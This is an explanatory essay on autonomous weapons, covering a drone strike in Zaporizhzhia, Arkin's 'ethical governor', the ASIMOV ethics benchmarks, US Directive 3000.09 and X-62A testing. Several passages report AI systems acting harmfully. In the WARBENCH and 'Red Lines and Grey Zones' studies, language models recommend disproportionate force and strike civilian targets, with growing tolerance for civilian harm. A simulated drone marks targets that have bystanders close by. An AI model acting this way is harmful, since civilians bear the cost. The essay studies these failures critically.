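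These percentages describe every object the software marks, but a single drone attacks only one of them. If it attacks the object with the highest score, its chance of hitting something military may be better than 28%. The operators on 6 July had also narrowed the search to one gas station, where most objects that looked like propane tanks probably were propane tanks. False alarms become the main problem when a drone searches a wide area, or when an army launches enough drones to attack everything they mark. In this strike, as far as anyone knows, the more serious faults were the choice of a civilian gas station and the drone's failure to get past a building.

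### Drones that take over from a pilot

Meduza reports that until now armies had used machine vision on a large scale only in the final stage of a drone's attack, which soldiers call the last mile. Both sides use software for this stage. The pilot flies the drone by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks that part of the image and steers the drone into the vehicle, even if the radio link fails. Because a person has selected the particular target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon.

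The pilot can filter out many of the false alarms. In the first example, suppose a pilot looks at all 68 marked objects, approves the 19 military ones and rejects nine in ten of the others. About 24 targets remain, and 79% of them are military. Given Holbrook's results, it is not safe to assume that a pilot will really look at each object, especially a tired pilot facing a screen full of boxes.

A pilot's approval can also go out of date. If the link fails five seconds before impact and a child runs up to the vehicle, nobody can call off the attack. The software may also lose the vehicle behind trees and lock onto a similar one on the other side. These risks are real, but they last for seconds and are limited to one place that the pilot has just seen.

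Drones that choose their own targets can be hard to tell from those that strike a target picked by an operator. A software change could turn one kind into the other without changing how the drone looks. According to Antena 3, some tests of the V2U involved only last-mile targeting, while others went further. It is also unclear which kind the American-made Hornet is. According to Chapple, an operator picks the object and the drone then strikes it, but Russian military bloggers cited by UNN say that the newer Hornet-2 can identify targets independently. The bloggers may be wrong, or the newer model may be different.

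### The military case under jamming

Armies have a strong reason to want drones that need no pilot. A jammer fills the frequencies that a drone uses with noise, so the pilot loses the picture and the controls. Even Starlink, the satellite internet service that guides many Ukrainian drones and that people long thought almost impossible to jam, has become vulnerable. The Insider reports that a new Russian system can disrupt it over about 20 square kilometres. Pilots are also prime targets themselves. A drone without a control antenna has no link for the enemy to cut, and Euromaidan Press notes that it gives Ukrainian electronic warfare systems no signal to lock onto. (It is not invulnerable. Ukrainian interceptor crews, working with police and the National Guard, have since shot one down over Zaporizhzhia.)

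Much of this argument supports a drone that finds its own way, not one that finds its own target. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that recognises features such as crossroads, works out where it is, and can fly on through a jammed area until satellite navigation returns. A circle of 20 square kilometres is about five kilometres across, so a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour could cross it in three minutes without choosing anything to attack.

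Armies tend to put jammers near the things they want to protect. If the target is a truck inside the jammed area, the pilot cannot see it, and nobody can store its position beforehand because it moves. The drone then has to recognise the truck without the pilot's help or turn back. The military case for autonomous target selection is therefore good for moving targets under heavy jamming, and it will persuade more commanders as jamming improves.

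It is much weaker for a gas station, because propane tanks do not move and the Russian operators could have marked one on a satellite image before launch. Recognition might still have improved the aim over the last few metres, and Kramer reports that such drones can be more accurate than munitions that fly to fixed coordinates. But improving the aim only requires the drone to find the tank that a person chose.

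Kramer also reports a bolder argument from some experts, that weapons should one day be required to carry AI. A shell or an unguided bomb has no information about what it will hit, while a drone with a camera can select or reject a target before it strikes. This would be an improvement if the software called off attacks when it detected people nearby. According to officials, the class list from Zaporizhzhia specified what the drone should hit, but it is not known whether the list also contained anything that would make the drone call off an attack.

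Ukraine also finds the military case persuasive. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until recently, said in July that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing any civilians. His statement deserves the same caution as the Ukrainian account of the Russian drone, since both come from a party to the war.

### Whose trust the launch required

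The drone had no antenna, so the launch crew had to depend on it completely. In the terms of Mayer and his co-authors, they accepted that they could neither monitor its approach nor control it by correcting its course or calling it back. Yet they hardly needed to trust it, because they had so little to lose. A Patriot crew that relies on a bad label may lose its own life or kill its own side's pilots, but a crew whose cheap drone fails over an enemy city loses only the drone. An army indifferent to civilian deaths can therefore launch a weapon it does not trust at all, simply to find out what it does.

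The commanders who approved the tests needed somewhat more confidence in the drones, at least enough to believe they would not turn back towards Russian troops. The stored route and the launch towards the city probably gave them most of that confidence.

Nobody needed Nvidia's trust to obtain its module. The company told Kramer that it sells the module to students, developers and startups and does not sell it in Russia, but that resellers offer it widely. Google could withdraw its work on a military contract when employees objected in 2018, but Nvidia has no such option with a part that anyone can buy second-hand. According to The Insider, Nvidia says it cannot track where each device goes after a sale.

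The people who bore the risk had no say in whether it was taken. Some Zaporizhzhia residents told the Times that the idea of machines deciding whom to kill was chilling, though years of bombardment by simpler weapons had already changed their lives.

Russian developers would also have found it hard to learn from the tests how far to trust the drone, because it sent back no data. They had to rely on outside observation, and Antena 3 mentions reconnaissance drones that can film the strikes and spies who are thought to report the damage. From a distance, the explosion beside the gas station on 6 July might have looked like a near success. The developers would have needed the drone's onboard record to find out why it hit the wall and whether it had recognised a tank by then, but the Ukrainians had the wreckage.

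## Attempts to build the laws of war into software

The software on the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently contained a list of objects to attack. Nearly two decades earlier, Ronald Arkin had designed software to stop an armed robot from attacking when the law forbids it. Arkin directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Georgia Tech, and the US Army paid for the work. According to Communications of the ACM, he proposed the project in 2006 and won three years of funding, though it was unclear whether or when the Pentagon would use the result. He called the software an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

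### How the ethical governor decides

The governor sits between the robot's control software and its weapons. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor can let it through, change the weapon or the aim, or block it.

Its rules are short database entries. Each is either a prohibition or an obligation, and has a plain description for the operator and a logical form for the computer. In logical form, for example, the ban on attacking cultural property applies if the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in permanent memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into temporary memory. These rules can add prohibitions, such as a ban on firing outside a marked zone, and they contain the obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys.

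The governor then works through a proposed attack in this order:

1. It checks that someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, and that there is a military need.
2. It turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone". The robot's certainty about what the target is must reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
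3. It tests every active prohibition, and a single true one blocks the attack.
4. It tests the obligations, and at least one must be true.
5. It takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries different release points. It rejects any that breaks a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected death and damage. If that harm is still too great for the importance of the target, it tries the next weapon.
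6. It fires if a weapon passes, and withholds fire if none does.

With F for prohibitions and O for obligations, the whole test fits on one line:

fire only if authorised ∧ certainty ≥ threshold ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ …) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ …) ∧ harm ≤ limit

The fourth step is stricter than the law. A soldier may attack any lawful target, but the governor fires only if an order requires it.

The limit in the fifth step comes from a table that ranks targets by importance from 1 to 5. A target ranked 1 justifies no civilian harm, a 2 justifies low harm, a 3 or 4 medium harm, and a 5 high harm. Arkin's team called these values purely hypothetical.

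The team ran the governor in a simulator. In one test, a drone found enemy troops at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, the governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would destroy a convoy and spare a nearby hospital and apartment building, though the people in a parked taxi might die. These tests showed that the logic runs, but not that a real robot could supply it with accurate information. The team listed accurate target recognition as a major assumption.

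### One imagined strike

Suppose a drone finds three enemy supply trucks parked 800 feet from a village clinic, with four farmworkers 300 feet from the trucks. The drone carries a 500-pound bomb and a Hellfire missile. The weapon data below were invented for the prototype, and the other figures were invented for this example.

| Input | Value | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and responsibility | Given by a named officer | A person |
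| Rules | Never attack hospitals; attack enemy convoys | Lawyers and commanders |
| Identity of the trucks | Enemy, 93% certain | Camera and recognition software |
| Required certainty | 90% | A person |
| Location of the clinic | 800 feet from the trucks | A map that people keep up to date |
| Civilians nearby | 4 farmworkers, 30 patients | Camera outdoors; a person's estimate indoors |
| Importance of the convoy | 2 out of 5 | A person |
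| Effects of the bomb | 90% effective; endangers civilians within 2,000 feet | People, from weapon tests |
| Effects of the missile | 20% effective; endangers civilians within 20 feet | People, from weapon tests |
| What counts as "low" harm | One death at most | A person |

The attack passes the first four steps. The bomb has to land within 1,000 feet of the trucks to destroy them, so it always lands within 1,800 feet of the clinic and endangers the patients. That is too much harm for a target of importance 2. The missile endangers no civilians, so the governor fires it, with a one-in-five chance of success.

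Now suppose the commander had rated the convoy 5 before take-off. The sensors would report the same scene, but the table would allow high civilian harm. The ban on attacking hospitals wouldn't stop the strike, because the prototype judged damage to a hospital by a separate radius for structural damage, which is only 500 feet for this bomb. The governor would drop the bomb with 30 patients inside the area where it predicts civilian casualties.

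A missing input can be just as dangerous. If a clinic isn't on the map, the governor never registers the statement "the target is near a hospital" as true, so it never applies the prohibition. It would have been little use at Minab, where the database still listed the school as a military site.

### Arkin's case for machines without fear

Arkin argued that a robot could behave better in battle than soldiers do. He never claimed that it could behave perfectly, which is a much higher standard. His best argument is that a robot has less need to shoot in self-defence. A soldier who thinks a stranger is reaching for a gun may shoot at once, and the law may excuse the mistake. A robot can wait to see what the stranger does, because its army can accept losing it. Arkin wrote that robots can and should put civilian lives above their own survival, though he conceded that nothing guarantees an army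 will build them that way.

He added that a machine doesn't panic or want revenge, and that it could record and report crimes by the soldiers beside it. As evidence of how human soldiers behave, he cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

The *Vincennes* case supports him, since a frightened crew trusted its own judgment over a machine that was right. But his argument works best for a robot that risks only itself, so the Tornado case supports him less than it first appears to. The Patriot crew fired because they thought a missile was about to hit them, but an unmanned battery would also have had reason to fire if it were protecting people nearby.

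A machine's lack of fear and anger would also prevent only some crimes. Those emotions explain why a soldier shoots a prisoner, but commanders have ordered many massacres calmly. A soldier can refuse such an order out of pity, while the governor can block only what is on its list, which the commander helps to write. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is accurate, most of the harm they described came from policy, which a machine without emotions would have carried out more consistently.

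### Can software judge proportionality?

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem, which the governor's fifth step tries to solve, is to choose the weapon and aim that harm the fewest civilians. The hard problem is to decide whether the military advantage justifies killing any civilians. No sensor measures military advantage, and nobody has a unit for comparing it with lives. The governor relies on a person to make that decision in advance by filling in the table.

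Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology, objected on principle. He argued that applying the law means interpreting it for a situation its drafters did not foresee, and that a person owes that consideration to anyone they are about to kill. Better software could eventually meet Sharkey's objection, but Asaro would object even to a machine that always reached the right result.

The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the laws of war place duties on people, who cannot transfer them to a machine. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and strictly limiting the rest.

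One of the main replies from supporters of such software is that people are also bad at weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. Two officers may disagree widely about how many deaths destroying a bridge would justify, but software would at least be consistent. However, an officer can notice that the bridge no longer matters because the enemy has crossed somewhere else, while software using a table filled in that morning would still give the bridge its old value.

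A better argument for such software is that the commander makes the legal judgment before launch and the software only keeps the weapon within the limits the commander set. Artillery crews already work this way, since they cannot call back a shell. The argument is convincing when the facts are unlikely to change before impact, as with a missile that searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, but it fails for a drone that circles a town for six hours. The Red Cross's proposed limits on area, duration and the presence of civilians rely on much of the same reasoning, so the practical dispute is mostly about weapons that search for a long time where people live.

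Cools and Maathuis found that attempts to turn the law of war and rules of engagement into software had mostly failed because the rules are too complex. They knew of no practical method for imitating the judgments that proportionality involves. Their review covered 45 articles from 2013 to 2023, many of them position papers, so it is better evidence of specialists' views than of what the newest software can do.

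### ASIMOV and the attempt to measure ethical difficulty

DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, awarded seven contracts for a programme named ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). The contractors are trying to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act in it. They are not building weapons or writing rules for them. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, compares the intended scale with the "technology readiness levels" that engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature an invention is.

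The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the work "wildly aspirational" and said DARPA did not know whether it was possible. Keller says the programme lasts 24 months, so it is nearly over if it began with the contracts in December 2024. DARPA does not seem to have published a finished benchmark. The most informative results are in two papers by contractors with Pentagon funding. Neither paper names ASIMOV, so their connection to it is an inference.

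*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a system developed partly at Kitware, one of the seven contractors. The paper breaks the Pentagon's five principles for AI into 43 testable attributes and then into 135 things a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle. Each recorded item has a difficulty of up to 100, and the drone passes or fails it.

Diller and colleagues tested a simulated quadcopter that searched for targets such as a mobile radar. It flew in 215 versions of a scene, with different numbers of civilians at different distances. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that had bystanders close by, even in the easier versions, and they concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

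This result is useful because it shows that the drone's recognition worked but made no difference to what it did. It is also unsurprising, since the listed conditions for engaging a target are confidence, several viewpoints and consistent labels, none of which concerns bystanders. The benchmark revealed an omission in the design that a buyer who looked only at the mission results would have missed.

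A test is rated only as difficult as its easiest factor, so that a drone can't earn credit for a hard test in which something was easy. In the example for detecting vehicles, the factors are daylight, rain, fog and altitude, which have little to do with ethics. Under this rule, a test in thick fog at noon would count as very easy because the light is good.

Failing an item can also raise a drone's score. In the paper's worked example, a drone passes three items of difficulty 30, 80 and 50 on its first run and scores 30, the lowest of them. On the second run it fails the easiest item and scores 50, the lowest difficulty among those it passed. Its average is 40, while a drone that passed everything twice would get 30. A separate "confidence" figure falls from 100% to 83%, so anyone who reads both numbers can see the failure, but a sales brochure might print only one.

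The other paper, Akay, Tolley and Abbass's *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), concerns how to combine ethical scores. All three are researchers at the University of New South Wales, which holds an ASIMOV contract together with Arizona State University, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). The paper compares two scenarios for using an autonomous weapon. The first scored 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, and the second scored 8 and 10. All the numbers were synthetic.

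Three formulas for weighting the two qualities gave these results:

| Weight on protecting forces | Weight on proportionality | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The first scenario ranks higher under two formulas and lower under the third. If w is the weight on protecting forces, the totals are equal when 15w + 4(1 − w) = 8w + 10(1 − w), which gives w = 6/13, or about 0.46. The ranking therefore depends on whether w is above or below 0.46.

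Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgment matters, since only the third formula included an expert's opinion. But the expert never said that proportionality deserved 93% of the weight. The formula gives more weight to whichever quality surprises the expert more in simulation. It rests on the odd idea that a quality should count for less if it varies little, so casualties would receive a low weight if they were high in every scenario. This may help distinguish scenarios, but it is a poor guide to what matters. A commander who trusted the final ranking would be trusting a choice of formula, probably without knowing it.

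### Language models and the law of war

Language models seem better suited to the hard problem than Arkin's logic, because they can discuss a situation that nobody has encoded in advance. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. The scenarios included human shields, protected sites and installations that both soldiers and civilians use. Each model recommended a course of action, and three language models graded the answers using checklists written by three specialists in military law.

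| Model | Recommendations that complied with the law | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total, and attacks on protected sites made up another 27%. Models that failed to mention a legal constraint also tended to break it, which suggests that they mostly overlooked the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer more than twice as often as Claude but complied with the law less often, so refusing was not a sign of legal skill.

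The last three models matter most for weapons because they are small enough to run without a link to a data centre. Li and colleagues ran them on a gaming laptop, where each decision took about 27 to 31 seconds. To make them faster, the researchers compressed them by storing each internal number in 4 bits instead of 16. Llama-3.2-3B then took 17 seconds, but its compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%.

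The ranking of the top models is less reliable. The three judges were GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so three of the four best-scoring models helped to mark their own work. Li and colleagues also date their tests to January and February 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March, so either a date is wrong or they had early access. A better set of judges would probably still find a large gap between big and small models.

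In an earlier test over many turns, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 directed countries through 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, a change that a test with single questions cannot detect. The average value for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

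These three general-purpose models had no military training and are now old, and newer ones may well do better. But both studies described the world to the models in writing, much as Arkin's simulator gave facts to the governor. A model on a drone would have to get those facts from a camera, so its recognition errors would add to its legal errors.

### Weapon reviews and systems that learn

Weapon reviews rest mainly on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules.

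Reviewers first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They can also attach conditions to an approval. For example, they might approve the REBAR quadcopter for use over open sea but forbid it in towns.

The review is fairly simple for a rifle, because the soldier will distinguish lawful targets from protected people and objects when firing it. An autonomous weapon does part of this itself, so the reviewers have to judge in advance how it will behave in places they haven't seen. To be 95% confident that it wrongly attacks a protected object in fewer than one case out of 1,000, they need about 3,000 tests without a mistake, because a weapon with that error rate has a 5% chance of passing that many (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The tests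 also have to resemble the real war.

A weapon that keeps learning in the field is almost impossible to review, because the software that passed in January will have changed by June. An army can solve that by freezing the software before the review. It will still want updates, though, perhaps every few weeks when the enemy changes its camouflage. Guidance from the Red Cross calls for a new review when a modification changes how a weapon works, but Article 36 does not define how large a modification has to be. Even a minor one may matter, since compression, which an engineer might describe as packaging, removed three-quarters of the Llama model's compliance.

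States do not have to publish their legal reviews of weapons, and only a minority are known to have a regular procedure for them. The public therefore has to trust both the weapon and the lawyers who approved it, usually without seeing the evidence for either.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing?

In his 2007 article "Killer Robots", the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asked who should be held responsible for the crime. His premise was that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for wrongful deaths in it.

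Sparrow argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons because nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and they can't control what a learning machine later decides. The commander ordered the mission but didn't choose the victims. The more autonomous the machine is, the less fair it seems to blame the programmers or the commander. The machine chose the victims, but punishing it makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own choices but cannot take full responsibility for them.

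Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro warn in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (2026) that legal and moral responsibility may diverge when AI makes value judgments. Human Rights Watch argues in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that opaque and unpredictable systems would make it hard to hold operators or developers accountable.

The usual reply to Sparrow's argument is that commanders remain responsible because they decide to launch. This works well in clear cases. An officer who knows that a drone ignores bystanders and sends it into a market is reckless, and the drone's autonomy does not excuse the officer. Sparrow's argument also requires a machine that makes real choices. Software that steers towards the highest-scoring propane tank hardly does that, and it is reasonable to treat it as a dangerous object that somebody released.

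The reply is weaker when everyone has been careful. Suppose a weapon passes an honest review with an error rate of one in 1,000, and an army uses it for 10,000 attacks. It will attack the wrong target about ten times. No commander could have foreseen any particular mistake, and war-crimes law generally punishes intent or, in some courts, recklessness. The people who approved the weapon could have predicted the total, so they are probably answerable for it if anyone is, but criminal trials are poorly suited to judging a policy. The state can still owe compensation even if no individual is guilty.

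This gap also exists when people make the decisions, though autonomy would give officials one more thing to blame. People approved the strike on the school in Minab, and the United States has still not publicly accepted responsibility.

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), Elke Schwarz insists that responsibility in war remains human. She would ask whether present conduct is leading to a more violent future, rather than how to make weapons comply with the law. A more accurate weapon, for example, can make it easier to comply with the law but also encourage an army to launch many more attacks.

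DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes software for training commanders that West Point cadets developed with Perceptronics Solutions. A student decides which tasks to give to autonomous weapons and which to human teams, and the software grades the decision with an "ethical score". The training also covers what the weapons can and cannot do. That strengthens the reply to Sparrow, because a commander who has learned a weapon's limits has fewer excuses for ignoring them. However, officers could start to cite a high score as an excuse after an attack goes wrong.

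## How the United States tests and approves autonomous weapons

Before U.S. forces use an autonomous weapon, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires training of the kind those West Point cadets worked on. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and the latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, called the new version the first major update since 2012. Michael Horowitz, who also worked on the nine-country experiment with aircraft recognition, ran the office that produced it. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023), he said one aim was to give people inside and outside the Pentagon the same understanding of the text.

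The directive bans no type of weapon. It is an internal order that binds the whole department, but it is not a law, and defence leaders can rewrite it.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The directive's glossary does not define the phrase. In 2018 the American government explained that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, and that the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A commander can exercise this judgment before launch by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon, and no one has to steer it or approve each attack.

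Several rules give the phrase some content:

- The weapon must finish its attack within a time and an area that match what the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator.
- Trained operators must find the controls easy to understand, including which actions are theirs and which are the machine's.
- The weapon must show its status, and operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
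- The armed services must certify that operators have had the training to use it with judgment and within the law.

The second rule could have saved the F/A-18 pilot in 2003, if Hawley is right that the officer who readied the launchers did not realise that doing so was an order to fire.

Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official claims that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved, but it does not require a human operator in the loop.

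### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. A drone that searches a district for any propane tank is therefore autonomous.

The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify because its operators had picked one gas station. Under the directive, a missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the selected targets will be in its seeker's view when the seeker switches on. If the drone started looking for tanks only when it reached the station, an American lawyer could argue that the operators had selected that station's tanks as a group, so the drone would not have needed a senior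 official's approval.

| Weapon | Senior approval? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | No | A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked |
| Supervised defence of crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, aimed only at objects | No | A Patriot in automatic mode |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles, aimed only at objects | No | A gun on an uncrewed ship that shoots down drones |
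| Non-lethal and non-kinetic force against objects | No | A jammer that picks its own targets |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes, twice | A drone that searches an area for tanks, or for soldiers |
| Mines, cyber weapons, and software that is not a weapon system | The directive does not apply | Landmines; probably Maven |

The exemptions for defensive weapons make sense because crews could not stop a mass of incoming missiles by hand. But they also cover the American weapon with the best-documented record of killing friendly pilots. The exemptions rely on an operator to supervise the weapon, and Hawley's research suggests that people are very bad at this kind of supervision.

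For weapons that need approval, three officials have to agree before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer. Before the weapon enters operational use, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment have to agree. They check the test results, the controls, the training and the legal review. If a service later changes the algorithms, the targets, the surroundings or the expected countermeasures so much that the old approval no longer covers the weapon, the service has to seek approval again. This rule is more definite than Article 36, which leaves open how large a change requires a new weapon review.

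The deputy secretary of defense can waive both approvals in cases of urgent military need. The testing rules and the law of war still apply under a waiver, but the officials who would have checked compliance no longer do so.

Outsiders can hardly tell how well the system works. In a critique of the revised directive, Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review that the 2012 version set up, and that a Pentagon official had refused to comment on individual weapons. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, every candidate qualified for an exemption, or the reviews were secret, and each explanation would justify a different level of confidence in the system.

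Recent defence acts require the secretary to explain any change to the directive to Congress within 30 days and to report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the act for 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, also requires the secretary to notify Congress of waivers. The public may not see any of these reports.

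### What the tests have to show

Tests must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and check that software changes made after the first operational tests have not weakened the safety features. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its operating environment that call for more testing.

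The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that designers have minimised failures. Minimising means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The Department of Defense says this does not mean the lowest possible risk, because a weapon that never fires would achieve that. The directive does not quantify these requirements or set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but one of the under secretaries oversees how those thresholds are set.

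The United States sets no numerical limit on error rates, so three officials decide what is acceptable for each weapon, and outsiders cannot compare their decisions. A fixed limit would also have drawbacks, since an error rate that is acceptable over an empty sea would be reckless in a city.

### The X-62A and the pilots who flew with it

The best-known American attempt to build trust through testing is DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019 and aimed to increase pilots' trust in combat automation. DARPA chose dogfighting as the test problem. A pilot who trusted software to handle close combat could let it fly the aircraft while directing several uncrewed aircraft.

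The work started in simulators. In August 2020, programs written by eight teams fought one another, and the winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. The score overstated the program's ability, because it had perfect information about its opponent's position. It also favoured head-on gun attacks, which pilots are not allowed to make in training because of the risk of collision.

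The next step was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft. AI programs first flew it in December 2022 over California, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. The developers had no major problems, but some results differed from those in the simulator. By September 2023 the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

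That September the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a pilot on board. The team began with defensive positions, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with head-on passes in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over at any moment. DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights, but it did not disclose who won.

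DARPA used a separate aircraft, an L-29 jet trainer at the University of Iowa, to study pilots' trust in AI. A pilot in the back seat worked on a battle-management task while the jet manoeuvred, and sensors recorded the pilot's physical responses and where the pilot looked. A pilot who kept looking out of the window was presumably checking on the AI, while one who carried on with the task presumably trusted it.

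This method avoids the weaknesses of a questionnaire but has its own. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's commands by hand, so a relaxed person in the back may have been trusting that pilot rather than the AI. Fewer glances out of the window also show only that a pilot relies more on the AI, which is good if the AI is reliable enough to justify it. To measure calibration, researchers would have to make the AI perform worse without warning and see whether the pilot started looking out again.

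Frank Kendall, then secretary of the air force, rode in the X-62A during mock combat in May 2024. He told reporters afterwards that he would trust its AI to decide whether to launch weapons. He may have had other evidence, but the flight was a poor reason to trust the AI with that decision. The AI had a single opponent and did not have to work out whether that aircraft was an enemy fighter, a friendly one or an airliner. In Lee and See's terms, his trust lacked specificity, because the AI's flying was no evidence that it could identify targets.

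The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will carry missiles and fly alongside piloted fighters. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, flew for the first time in August and October 2025, and the air force planned to decide on production in its 2026 financial year. In late 2025, two uncrewed jets built elsewhere, Turkey's Kızılelma and the MQ-28, which Boeing builds in Australia, each destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile.

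American air force leaders have said that a person will decide when these aircraft fire. If so, and if the aircraft have no autonomous mode, the directive classes them as semi-autonomous and does not require senior approval. Software that can already fly the aircraft, follow other aircraft and aim a missile is close to being able to choose a target too, so the classification may eventually depend on which functions the air force switches on.

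### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon passes every test. If it fails at a true rate of p, and the trials are independent of one another, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the failure rate for which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. By the same rule, a weapon review would need 3,000 tests without an error for an error rate of one in 1,000.

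| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed (95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 21, the number of X-62A flights | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

At ten flights a day, 30,000 flights would take more than eight years. Each failure also increases the number of trials needed. To show a failure rate below 1%, testers need about 300 trials if none fail, about 470 if one fails, and about 630 if two fail.

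The 95% describes how reliably the test rejects bad weapons, so some will still pass. A weapon that fails once in 100 uses has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, so an army that tests 20 such weapons should expect to pass one of them. A bad weapon can also pass if its supplier keeps adjusting it and repeating the test until it gets a run with no failures.

By this standard, the X-62A's 21 flights provide very little evidence of reliability. The team changed nearly 5,000 lines of software per flight on average, so the flights did not test the same system, and strictly speaking every change restarts the count. The developers were looking for faults, which is the purpose of early flights. Anyone who trusted the aircraft by September 2023 was mainly trusting the team, its procedures and the pilots with their hands near the controls.

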